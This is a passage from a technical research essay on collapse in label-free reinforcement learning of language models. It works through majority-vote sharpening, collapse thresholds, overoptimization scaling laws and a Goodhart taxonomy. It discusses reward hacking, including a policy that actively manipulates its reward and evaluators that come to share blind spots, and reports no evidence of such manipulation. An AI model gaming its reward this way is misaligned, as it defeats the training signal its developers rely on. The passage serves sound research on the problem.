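Suppose that half of the problems lean towards + and half towards −, all with the same confidence $|z| = a$. Their effects on $v$ then cancel, $\langle F \rangle$ is 0, and each problem sharpens on its own. Now let random variation in the votes push every logit slightly towards +, by an amount $w$. The problems that lean towards + become more confident and those that lean towards − become less so. If drift increases with confidence, the + side now pulls harder than the − side, and the push grows:

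$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \eta\,\lambda^2\,F'(a)\,w.$$

The slope $F'(a)$ is positive when $a < \ln(2+\sqrt{3}) \approx 1.32$, or equivalently when the leading answer has a probability below 0.79. Above that point, drift weakens as confidence rises, the − side pulls harder, and the push shrinks.

The outcome depends on how far the push grows before the problems become that confident. Confidence rises at the rate $\eta F(a)/N$. Dividing one rate by the other gives $d\ln w/da = \lambda^2 N F'(a)/F(a)$, and integrating up to the maximum drift $F^* \approx 0.096$ gives the total growth:

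$$\ln\frac{w_{\text{end}}}{w_{\text{start}}} = \lambda^2 N \ln\frac{F^*}{F(a)}.$$

If the push starts at $\delta$ and has to reach about 1 to flip the problems on the losing side, the critical number of problems is

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^*/F(a)]}.$$

If $a = 0.5$, for example, the leading answer starts at a probability of 0.62 and the drift is 0.0576. The logarithm of 0.096/0.0576 is about 0.514. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula gives $4.61/(0.01 \times 0.514)$, or about 900 problems. The push grows about 100-fold with 900 problems, whereas with 100 it would grow only 1.7-fold before dying away. Doubling $\lambda$ would lower the threshold to about 220 problems. Starting from more confident answers, with $a = 1$, would raise it to about 8,000.

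This account is compatible with cancellation in the early steps. As long as different problems favor different answers, their effects on the shared parameter nearly cancel, leaving a small imbalance. Training on many problems gives that imbalance more time to grow. Nobody has tested whether the slight alignment that Wilson and colleagues found between the errors of different steps is such an imbalance.

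### Tests in simulation and in a small network

Ding simulated the model with random samples, actual votes and small batches. Above a threshold number of problems, every problem ended with the same answer, and the reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance level. With the values in the example above, the threshold was 536 problems instead of 900, because noisy votes produce an initial push larger than 0.01 and the losing side flips before the push reaches 1. Across twelve combinations of shared strength and initial confidence, the threshold ranged from 60 to 8,740 problems, but the growth the formula predicted at the threshold was always roughly the same, about 14-fold. When every problem started above the critical confidence, none flipped.

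The simulations confirm the algebra, but they don't show that language models behave this way. The threshold of 536 is close to where He and colleagues saw stable training start to collapse. This isn't evidence for the theory, because $\lambda$ was chosen freely and no one has measured it in a language model.

The results on samples per problem seem to conflict. In the simulations, going from 3 to 16 samples raised the threshold from 548 to 1,557 problems, which makes larger groups look safer. But when He and colleagues trained on the full set of about 17,000 problems, training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per problem and within 220 with 16, while runs with 8 or fewer lasted the whole pass. Both findings can be true, because the first concerns how many problems a run can tolerate and the second concerns how quickly it fails when it has far too many.

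Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with labels, different versions were right 82% to 92% of the time. Training then continued with majority voting alone. In the ordinary network, collapse became more common with more problems and with a higher sampling temperature, which makes the answers more random.

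A second version removed the shared direction. It ran the network on the digits, ran it again with the two halves swapped, and subtracted one output from the other, which cancels anything that pushes all answers the same way. None of the 168 runs with this version collapsed. When Ding added back a shared bias at least as strong as a problem's effect on itself, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is the best evidence for the theory because it changes the supposed cause directly.

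The forecasts were much less successful. For each network and number of problems, Ding measured the initial strength of the shared direction and simulated whether most runs would collapse. The forecasts were right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. They ranked risky runs above safe ones fairly well, but the average predicted chance of collapse was 46%, and the actual rate was 71%. One network was so confident at the start that the theory predicted almost no growth in a shared push, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. In some networks, the connections between problems changed within the first pass through the data, so the initial measurements soon became outdated.

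As a remedy, the theory suggests adding a bonus for variety in the answers pooled across a batch. The bonus is the entropy of the average answer distribution, and it has no effect while + and − are equally common. In the simulations, a bonus weight of 0.5 or more prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the Transformer, 7 of 8 runs collapsed without the bonus and none of 24 did with it, but accuracy with the bonus still fell to chance. The networks gave both answers equally often, following a rule unrelated to the task, so checking only for identical answers would have missed the failure. The bonus had blocked only one shared direction, and the networks moved along another.

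Ding's paper is a single-author preprint, and it includes no test on a pretrained language model. Its networks choose between two answers, or up to six in some simulations, while a mathematics problem can have thousands of possible answers. The theory offers a plausible reason why collapse depends on the number of problems, but developers can't yet use it to work out how many are too many.

### What sets the onset

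With self-generated rewards, the initial model matters as much as the data. He and colleagues trained several models with majority voting on the same problems. Reward accuracy dropped to nearly zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, but stayed above 0.8 throughout for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the fine-tuned model from the programming study. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a fine-tuned version improved at first and collapsed later. The base models in both families started with higher entropy than the fine-tuned ones, which fits the prediction that uncertain models collapse more easily.

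However, fine-tuning doesn't always help. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated its majority-vote reward about as early as the base model, while the version with extra mathematical pretraining remained stable. The smaller model stayed stable longer in both size comparisons, though two pairs are too few to establish a trend. Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable for much longer than the 4-billion-parameter version, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama variant lasted about 40 steps longer than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart.

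He et al. propose measuring a model's suitability for reinforcement learning by its Model Collapse Step, the first step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during majority-vote training. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families lasted 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. Models that lasted longer also gained more on the 2024 AIME when trained with reference answers. The collapse step predicted those gains better than a common alternative, the difference between a model's success rate with 256 attempts and with one. The seven diagnostic runs used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training would have.

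The measure has some weaknesses. Reward accuracy is defined by comparison with reference answers, although the researchers describe the measure as needing none. The seven values fall into two groups, three at 22 steps or fewer and four at 112 or more, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between the groups. Accuracy peaks long before reward accuracy falls below 1%, so the measure can rank models but comes too late to signal when to stop training.

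Results from training with correct rewards also suggest that the outcome depends on the initial model. In their runs on eight labeled mathematics problems, Rahman and colleagues recorded when the training reward first came within 1% of its maximum. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took only 55, and by then it had gained little more than a third as much on MATH-500. The researchers found that models that reach the maximum quickly tend to memorize answers, often with reasoning that doesn't support them. So a model whose answers agree early in training under majority voting may also be one that would learn little from correct rewards.

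With a fixed reward model, the onset of overoptimization depends mainly on the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, changing the reward model's size moved the peak, while changing the policy's size hardly moved it. A developer who wants a later peak can therefore improve the reward model and keep the same starting policy. Majority voting has no separate scorer to improve, so the developer has to start from a different model or change the number and difficulty of the problems.

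## Do the two kinds of curve have the same shape?

Nobody seems to have checked directly. A search of the preprint literature in October 2026 found no paper that fits either gold-reward formula to a label-free run, although a single search can't rule one out. Papers on label-free training do cite the reward-model work. *Two is better than one*, for instance, cites Gao and colleagues when it describes early improvement followed by decline as a case of Goodhart's law, but it doesn't test either formula.

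On mathematical grounds alone, both kinds of curve should start out nearly straight when plotted against $d$, whatever the reward. They must differ far beyond the peak, because accuracy can't fall below a certain floor, while the gold-reward formulas have no lower limit. Whether they match in between is an open question, and a few published runs come close to having the measurements needed to answer it.

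### Why both curves start out straight

Suppose a small update makes high-reward responses slightly more probable, multiplying the probability of each response by about $1 + \varepsilon(r - \bar r)$. Here $\bar r$ is the initial policy's average reward on the prompt and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. The KL divergence is then about $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r)/2$, so $d$ is about $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sd}(r)/\sqrt{2}$. Meanwhile the average of any other score $g$ changes by about $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Cov}(r, g)$. Dividing one by the other removes $\varepsilon$:

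$$\Delta g \approx \sqrt{2}\;\mathrm{corr}(r, g)\;\mathrm{sd}(g)\;d.$$

The correlation and the standard deviation are both calculated over the initial policy's responses. If 40% of those responses are correct, correctness has a standard deviation of 0.49. With a correlation of 0.3 between reward and correctness, accuracy rises by about 0.21 per unit of $d$, which is about 2 percentage points at a divergence of 0.01 nats.

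This argument holds wherever the reward comes from. It also covers rewards that change with the policy, because the initial policy determines the reward at the start, and any later change in the reward acts on a policy shift that is still small. In a real network, an update won't follow the reward exactly, but the result still holds if $r$ stands for the actual change in each response's log-probability. An early rise in proportion to $d$ in two runs is therefore weak evidence that they follow the same law.

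The reinforcement-learning formula fails this requirement because its slope is infinite at zero. With the earlier illustrative constants, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the formula gives a gain of more than $\sqrt{2}\,d$ whenever $d$ is below about 0.36 (a KL divergence of 0.13 nats). Gold scores have unit variance in that experiment, so for normally distributed rewards this gain exceeds the square-root limit that Aouad and colleagues prove. It would be more surprising for a label-free run to match the formula in this range than to depart from it, so a fair comparison should exclude the range.

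### How far sharpening can go

Sharpening uses up only a limited amount of KL divergence. Let $p_a$ be the initial probability of final answer $a$, and $q_a$ its probability after training. The divergence over whole responses splits into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a q_a \log\frac{q_a}{p_a} + \sum_a q_a\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid a)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid a)\big).$$

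The sum on the left measures the change in the answers, and the sum on the right measures the change in the wording of the responses that reach each answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* argues, as do He and colleagues, that majority voting on a single problem ends with all the probability on the answer that was most likely at the start. The answer part then equals $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is that answer's initial probability. In the limit that He and colleagues derive, the remaining responses keep their relative proportions, so the wording part is zero and the total is $\ln(1/p)$.

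Raising an answer's probability from 0.4 to 1 takes a KL divergence of 0.92 nats, so the curve stops at $d = 0.96$. An answer that starts at 0.9 needs only 0.11 nats. On a ten-option question, the most likely answer has a probability of at least 0.1, so the divergence never exceeds 2.3 nats. Optimizing against a reward model has no such limit, because the policy can always move further towards responses that the model overrates.

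Under this idealized vote, accuracy on a single problem moves in only one direction, and a peak appears only in the average over problems. By contrast, *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* constructs an example with a single prompt in which training on self-certainty, a confidence reward, first raises accuracy and then lowers it, even though normalizing the rewards keeps every update bounded.

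A peak produced by sharpening alone can look a lot like overoptimization of a reward model. One example is the set of ten invented problems from the discussion of sharpening in which accuracy rose and then fell back. On six of the problems, the majority answer is correct and starts with probability 0.8. On the other four, the majority answer is wrong and starts at 0.35, while the correct answer starts at 0.3. Average accuracy starts at 0.600, peaks at 0.624 when $d$ is about 0.30, and returns to 0.600 at $d = 0.74$, where the curve ends. The table compares the rescaled curve with the two gold-reward formulas.

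| Distance, as a multiple of the peak distance | Sharpening alone, gain as a share of the peak gain | Best-of-n formula | Reinforcement-learning formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.66 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 2.1 | 0.34 | −0.21 | 0.54 |
| 2.5 | 0 (end of the curve) | −1.25 | 0.21 |

The sharpening curve stays between the two formulas to its end, although the example contains no reward model and no unfamiliar responses. Other starting probabilities would give different curves, many with no peak. But the example shows that a rough match around the peak is weak evidence about the cause.

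In real training, most of the divergence probably comes from changes in wording rather than in the final answer. He and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.057 with 32 problems. If that is an average per token, it comes to about 28 nats over a 500-token response, roughly twelve times the most that sharpening could add for an answer whose initial probability is at least 0.1. A label-free run can therefore keep moving along the horizontal axis long after its answers stop changing. If the vertical axis is accuracy on the same problems, the curve has a flat tail, which neither gold-reward formula allows.

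### Scores with a floor

Gao and colleagues accept that their formulas imply an unbounded loss in the limit of optimization. Accuracy can't fall below zero. On the rescaled vertical axis, where 0 is the starting value and 1 is the peak, the lowest possible point is

$$-\frac{\text{starting accuracy}}{\text{peak accuracy} - \text{starting accuracy}}.$$

In the runs by Shafayat and colleagues, majority voting roughly doubled the initial accuracy at its peak, so zero accuracy is about −1 on a scale where the peak gain is 1. The reinforcement-learning formula reaches −1 at 3.6 times the peak distance, or about 13 times the KL divergence at the peak. The formula could in principle hold up to that point, but beyond it the predicted accuracy is below zero.

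When a policy gives the same answer to every problem, its accuracy usually levels off a little above zero, because that answer is right for some problems. *Two is better than one* reports such a run on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The reward was a soft vote, which gave each response a score equal to the share of parseable answers that agreed with it, plus a small bonus for using the required answer format. Accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 35.4% to 1.4% within 20 steps and stayed there for the remaining 140. An accuracy of 1.4% is 7 problems out of 500, about what one would expect from a policy whose answers have converged on a common number.

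The floor also depends on the test. In another run on the same model, which combined the vote with self-certainty, the policy's accuracy fell from a peak of 53.6% to a final 2.4% on MATH-500, but only from 31.0% to 19.9% on the ten-option questions of MMLU-Pro. A formula in $d$ can therefore describe both curves only if its constants depend on the test.

Part of this contrast comes from the choice of measure. The formulas allow an unlimited fall because the gold score has no lower bound. If researchers trained a policy against a learned reward model on mathematics problems and plotted accuracy, that curve would have a floor too, as the win rates of Rafailov and colleagues did. Researchers would need such a curve to determine how much of the difference remains.

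### Training steps and distance

Most label-free studies plot accuracy against training steps. Steps could stand in for $d$ if the two were proportional, because dividing by the position of the peak removes any constant factor. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the step count when they used no KL penalty, so $d$ was roughly proportional to steps in their runs. In Shafayat and colleagues' run, however, KL divergence jumped just as accuracy began to fall, so each step around the collapse increased $d$ far more than earlier steps did.

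*Two is better than one* reports accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, at several steps for the soft-vote run and a self-certainty run. The model scored 1.7% before training. The last column of the table gives the calculated distance, as a multiple of the peak distance, at which $x(1 - \ln x)$ would equal the observed share of the peak gain.

| Reward | Step | Accuracy on GSM8K | Share of the peak gain | Distance the formula would require |
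|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft vote | 60 | 75.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Soft vote | 120 | 71.8% | 0.96 | 1.31 |
| Soft vote | 140 | 0.0% | −0.02 | 2.74 |
| Self-certainty | 40 | 72.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Self-certainty | 80 | 64.8% | 0.89 | 1.51 |
| Self-certainty | 140 | 44.9% | 0.61 | 2.01 |
| Self-certainty | 160 | 22.4% | 0.29 | 2.41 |
| Self-certainty | 200 | 0.0% | −0.02 | 2.74 |

If distance grew in proportion to steps, neither run would fit the formula. At twice the peak step, the formula would give 0.61 of the peak gain, but the soft-vote run still had 0.96 and the self-certainty run 0.89. The soft-vote run then lost all of its gain within the next 20 steps.

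But distance may not have grown in proportion to the number of steps. The self-certainty run would fit the formula if the policy had moved away from its starting point at a fairly even pace, slowing somewhat after the peak. The soft-vote run would fit if the KL divergence had risen more than fourfold between steps 120 and 140. That is a large jump, but Shafayat and colleagues saw a sharp jump in a similar run. Stretching the horizontal axis can turn one single-peaked curve into almost any other, so a plot against steps can't confirm or refute the formula, except where accuracy reaches its floor.

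The vertical scale in this example also needs caution. In the same paper, training on reference answers took the model from 1.7% to 66.5% in 20 steps, which suggests that most of the gain came from learning the answer format. Using 50% as the starting value would exclude most of that gain, but the soft-vote run would then need an even larger jump in distance. Each result comes from a single run.

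### Tokens and responses

Studies also differ in whether they report KL divergence per token or per response. If the average response length stays the same, the two versions of $d$ differ by a constant factor, which rescaling removes. But length often changes a great deal. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, the confidence rewards cut the average response from about 7,300 tokens to around 1,000 or fewer.

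If the divergence stayed at 0.01 nats per token throughout such a run, the whole-response divergence would fall from 73 nats to about 10 as responses got shorter, and $d$ would fall from 8.5 to 3.2. A curve plotted against whole-response distance would therefore move back toward smaller distances as training continued. In the soft-vote run, responses grew longer after the collapse, which would have the opposite effect. Either unit is valid, but readers can convert between them only if a study reports response length.

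Rescaling also doesn't make KL divergence comparable across optimization methods. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning give different rescaled curves even against the same fixed reward model. Shafayat and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, but with the RLOO algorithm and a weak KL penalty, whereas the gold-reward formula comes from PPO runs without a penalty. If their accuracy curve didn't match $x(1 - \ln x)$, the cause could be the algorithm rather than the self-generated reward.

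### Using the reward as the horizontal axis

Plotting gold reward against proxy reward might seem to help here, since it made best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning look more alike in Gao and colleagues' results. It would avoid the problem with response length, and nearly every label-free study records the proxy reward.

For majority voting, plotting accuracy against the vote reward fails once the reward saturates, because all later changes in accuracy fall on one vertical line. He and colleagues trained on 32 problems until the vote reward came close to 1, and accuracy on those problems stayed high. Shafayat and colleagues also drove the vote reward to its maximum, but accuracy collapsed. Both runs end at the same place on the horizontal axis, with opposite results.

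Self-certainty has no upper limit, so it could keep spreading the points out, but its value depends on vocabulary size, which makes different model families hard to compare. It is also a poor indicator of how much accuracy a run has lost. In the programming study, self-certainty had risen sharply by step 100 under all four confidence rewards, but accuracy had levelled off under some of them and was falling under others. Proxy reward is useful as a second axis for runs that share a reward and haven't saturated it.

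### A test on rescaled curves

A direct test needs three measurements at each checkpoint: accuracy on held-out problems, KL divergence from the initial policy over whole responses, and average response length. To estimate the divergence, a researcher samples responses from the trained policy and averages the difference between their log-probabilities under the trained and initial policies. The researcher then divides the gain over the starting accuracy by the peak gain, and divides $d$ by its value at the peak to get $x$. The rescaled data can be compared directly with $x(1 - \ln x)$, which has no constants to adjust.

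The peak is hard to locate because the curve is flat there. It is safer to fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the points up to the peak, leaving out the very start, and then use the fit to predict the fall. Gao and colleagues checked their formulas in much the same way. The best-of-n parabola should get the same test, since Rafailov and colleagues found that a quadratic in $d$ fitted their data about as well.

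The test set has to be large enough to distinguish the reinforcement-learning formula from the parabola. If accuracy doubles from 15% to 30%, the two differ by only about 2 percentage points at 1.5 times the peak distance, which is less than the 3.3 points that one problem is worth on a single year's AIME. The difference is easier to detect at twice the peak distance, where it is about 9 points, but a run that collapses suddenly may pass through that region between two checkpoints. The soft-vote run went from nearly its best accuracy to zero between evaluations 20 steps apart, so researchers would have to save checkpoints much more often around the collapse.

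Two published experiments provide nearly all the data needed for the comparison. Shafayat and colleagues plot the vote reward, the per-token divergence and held-out accuracy over the same steps, through the peak and the collapse. Plotting the whole run on the rescaled axes would also require the response lengths from their logs. Without those lengths, the comparison is reasonable only for the part of the run in which length was stable.

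He and colleagues plot KL divergence by step for training sets of different sizes, and for the same experiment they track both the vote reward and the reward that reference answers would have given. The sets of 512 problems or more all led to collapse. These data allow a test that doesn't depend on Gao and colleagues' formula. If label-free runs follow any common law with one constant for distance and one for height, the curves from the different sets should coincide after rescaling. If they don't, no such law describes even this one model and reward. The test would first require establishing whether the published KL values are per token or per response.

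*Two is better than one* and the programming study report accuracy and reward but no KL curve. The researchers could still compute one from any checkpoints they saved.

A control run would make a mismatch easier to interpret. A researcher could train two policies from the same initial model, with the same problems and algorithm, one on its own votes and the other against a fixed reward model, and measure the accuracy of both. If both curves differed from $x(1 - \ln x)$ in the same way, the cause would be the task, the measure or the algorithm. If only the curve from the self-generated reward differed, that reward would be the likely cause.

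## Do the same forms of Goodhart's law apply?

One can compare the mechanisms behind the two declines even without fitted curves. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four types (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) and note that several often occur together. Gao and colleagues applied all four to reward models. Self-generated rewards fit the extremal and causal types well and the regressional type only in part. The label-free experiments described so far give no reason to invoke the adversarial type.

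### Regressional: selecting for error

In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Selecting for a high proxy score also selects for positive noise, so the goal's value is lower than the proxy score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.

Gao and colleagues put a number on the shortfall. Let $X$ be the gold reward, $Z$ independent noise and $\hat X = X + Z$ the proxy reward. If $X$ and $Z$ are both normally distributed,

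$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

Suppose both averages are 0 and the noise has half the variance of the gold reward. The fraction is then 2/3, so a response with a proxy score of 3 has an expected gold reward of 2, and one with a proxy score of 6 has an expected gold reward of 4. The expected gold reward keeps rising with the proxy score, though the gap between them widens. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold reward did fall, so they conclude that either the noise breaks these assumptions or another type of Goodhart effect is present.

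"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" connects regressional Goodhart to the constant $\alpha$ in its formulas. Proxy scores rise roughly in proportion to $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the paper treats the difference between that slope and $\alpha$ as the regressional loss. This interpretation fits best-of-n sampling, where $\alpha$ is the initial slope of the gold reward. It is less clear for reinforcement learning, where the formula contains $\log d$, whose value depends on the units. Measuring KL divergence in bits instead of nats would add about 0.18 to $\alpha/\beta$ without any change in the run, so the split between the two constants partly depends on the choice of unit.

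A majority vote is also noisy because it uses a limited number of samples, but reducing this noise doesn't always help. Suppose each sample gives the correct answer with probability 0.4 and a single wrong answer with probability 0.6. A vote of nine samples picks the correct answer 27% of the time, a vote of 25 does so 15% of the time, and a vote of 101 only about 2% of the time. If the two probabilities are swapped, these figures become 73%, 85% and 98%. More samples make the vote a better measure of which answer is most common, but that answer can be wrong. In the formula above, by contrast, less noise always brings the gold reward closer to the proxy.

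The regressional type fits better across many problems. Common answers tend to be correct, but some are common for other reasons, so training on votes should help by less than the rising reward suggests. Liao and colleagues trained five models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on each of three mathematics benchmarks. Training with ordinary majority voting raised accuracy in all 15 cases, even though wrong majorities were frequent on the harder problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average accuracy rose from 23.1% to 35.4%. Some of these gains probably came from learning to finish within the length limit or to use the answer format, since Qwen3-4B scored 0% on the 2024 AIME before training. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors of different votes mostly cancel in the early updates, which also fits the regressional type because independent noise would cancel too.

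*Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest type to beat, because a Bayesian estimate can correct for the noise. When the reward comes from a vote, this correction would give less weight to problems with narrow majorities. It could not identify which majorities are wrong, because the most common answer would still be the best guess on any one problem.

### Extremal: leaving the range where the proxy worked

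In extremal Goodhart, optimization moves the system to a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The proxy may be a simplified model, such as a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, whose errors grow outside that stretch. Or the relationship itself may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speeds it was built for.

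For reward models, Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the comparison data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and training then produces answers far longer than any in the data. They expect this form of Goodhart's law to be mainly responsible for the fall in gold reward, and therefore for the $\beta$ term. On this interpretation, $\beta$ shrinks as reward models grow because larger ones score unfamiliar responses more accurately. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the shape of the curves and did not measure it separately.

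A self-generated reward has no comparison data to move away from, and it depends on the policy, so "far" can't simply mean an unusual response. Manheim and Garrabrant define both the goal and the metric as functions of a system's state. That state can be a single response when the reward model is fixed, but it has to be the whole policy when the reward is a vote, because each policy has one level of agreement and one level of accuracy on a given set of problems. Here, a policy is far from the initial one if agreement among its samples no longer indicates correctness as it did at the start. KL divergence is only a rough guide to this. A policy that switched to writing its solutions in French would have a large divergence, but its votes might be as informative as before.

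Constant answers are a clear case. Suppose the initial policy can solve half of the problems in a set. On those, all eight samples agree on the correct answer half of the time, and on the other problems they all agree on a wrong answer 2% of the time. A unanimous vote is then right about 96% of the time. If training produces a policy that answers 1 to every problem, every vote is unanimous but right only when the correct answer is 1. The relationship between unanimity and correctness has changed, as the relationship does for the wind gauge.

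Repetition is closer to the example of answer length. A high average log-probability may partly reflect the model's ability to identify the next step in an ordinary solution, but in a padded response it mostly reflects how easy it is to predict text that repeats earlier text. The confidence reward is still calculated exactly from the policy's probabilities, so unlike a reward model's score, it contains no estimation error.

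Some label-free failures don't require the policy to move far from its starting point. In the example with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the vote usually favors the wrong answer from the first step, and making that answer certain takes a KL divergence of only 0.51 nats. Such wrong majorities can produce a peak in average accuracy without any change of regime, so a $\beta$ fitted to a label-free run can't be read as a measure of extremal Goodhart alone.

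### Causal: agreement without knowledge

Selecting among existing cases differs from intervening to change them. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate causal Goodhart with someone who uses an accurate model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If they build enough windmills in one area, the windmills slow the wind and make the model wrong there.

Best-of-n sampling and ordinary voting only select among a model's responses and leave the policy unchanged, so a developer can take votes from an untrained model repeatedly without making those votes less informative. Reinforcement learning intervenes by changing the policy that produces the responses.

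Gao and colleagues again use answer length as their example for reward models. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so length predicts quality in the comparison data, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. They expect the effect on their curves to look much like regressional Goodhart, with some optimization wasted but no fall in true reward.

Agreement and correctness also have a common cause. When a model can solve a problem, its samples tend to reach the same answer, and that answer tends to be right. Training that rewards agreement can raise it either by improving the model's ability to solve problems or by giving the model a default answer. Manheim and Garrabrant call the second route metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher changing students' grades. The collapsed policy in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment reached full agreement without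 solving the problems.

Overoptimizing a self-generated reward can do more harm than overoptimizing a learned reward model. The longer answers that a reward model may favor aren't necessarily worse, but increasing agreement on a wrong answer wastes effort and lowers accuracy.

Policy-dependent rewards add a feedback loop. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) discuss objectives that depend on the model's current parameters, a property known as performativity. Their example is a recommendation system that changes its users' tastes and therefore the data it later learns from. They leave such objectives out of their main argument because they consider the research too preliminary. A self-generated reward creates this loop within training, without users or new data.

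### Adversarial: a policy with its own goals

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent whose goals differ from those of the person using the metric. In the standard example, which may not be true, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Gao and colleagues apply the term to a policy that actively manipulates its reward model. They did not expect to see this in their results because their models were not capable enough, and they warn that their formulas may not hold for models capable of it.

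The label-free experiments described so far include no reports of a policy manipulating its reward in pursuit of another goal. Collapse can happen without such manipulation. Ding's simulated problems consist of little more than a few adjustable numbers, yet they all ended on the same answer, so a constant answer is not evidence of strategy. Better evidence would be a response with explicit reasoning for choosing a number because the other samples are likely to give it. Researchers would have to search the responses for such reasoning, because accuracy curves don't show it.

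More recently, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation of learned scorers as a separate class of failure, typical of reward models and of language models that act as judges. It also describes policies and evaluators that adapt to each other until they share blind spots. With a self-generated reward, one network is both the policy and the evaluator, so it has the same blind spots in both roles from the start.

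How often the adversarial type occurs also depends on how broadly one defines it. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where someone ties an agent's incentives to a metric and the agent's efforts then cause an extremal effect. By that standard, almost any reinforcement-learning run against a flawed reward would qualify, including those of Gao and colleagues. The post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the category is too broad to be very useful. Active manipulation is the more useful test here because it distinguishes strategy from the ordinary effects of gradient updates.

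### Heavy tails and bounded rewards

Another way to classify failures is by how large the proxy's errors can get. Developers use a KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point, where the proxy should be more reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that this penalty can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an error larger than $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$.

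The proof constructs a policy that does well on paper. Let $q(t)$ be the probability that a response from the initial policy has a reward above $t$. The new policy raises this probability to $c/t$ and leaves everything else in proportion. Rewards of at least $t$ now occur with probability $c/t$, so they add at least $c$ to the average. The cost in KL divergence is about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{q(t)}.$$

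With a heavy tail, $\log(1/q(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence needed for a gain of $c$ shrinks to 0 as $t$ grows. The table gives an example with $q(t) = e^{-\sqrt{t}}$ and $c = 10$. If the reward were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a gain of 10 would require at least 2.5 nats.

| Threshold $t$ | New probability of a reward above $t$ | Gain in average reward | KL divergence (nats) | Rényi divergence of order 2 (nats) |
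|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 12.0 | 0.68 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10.6 | 0.26 | 22.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.01 | 977 |

In the last row, all but one response in 100,000 are as likely to be good as before. If the high rewards come from errors, the policy has gained a lot of reward but almost no quality, and a KL penalty would barely increase. The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* considers it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing.

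The last column shows a possible remedy from *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which is to limit the Rényi divergence of order 2. KL divergence averages the logarithms of the factors by which responses became more probable. Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the factors first and then takes the logarithm, so a few responses that became vastly more probable dominate it. Zhang and colleagues prove that this limit keeps the gain in reward finite for a broad family of heavy tails, including the one in the table. In their experiments, it also kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did.

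Real reward models may not have heavy tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* reports that one open reward model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores also found little to exploit. Using the best sequence in 1% of responses would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

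Light tails alone do not prevent overoptimization. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, and the paper suggests that their proxies' errors depended on quality. A footnote gives an example of how quality can then fall without heavy tails. Quality $V$ is normal with a variance of 1, and the error is normal with a variance of 4 when $V$ is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The average quality is about 0.74 among responses whose total score exceeds 1, but only about 0.34 among those that exceed 3, because mediocre responses with large errors outnumber the excellent ones. As the threshold rises further, average quality recovers and approaches 1, not 0 as the footnote states, because responses near $V = 1$ need the smallest error to pass.

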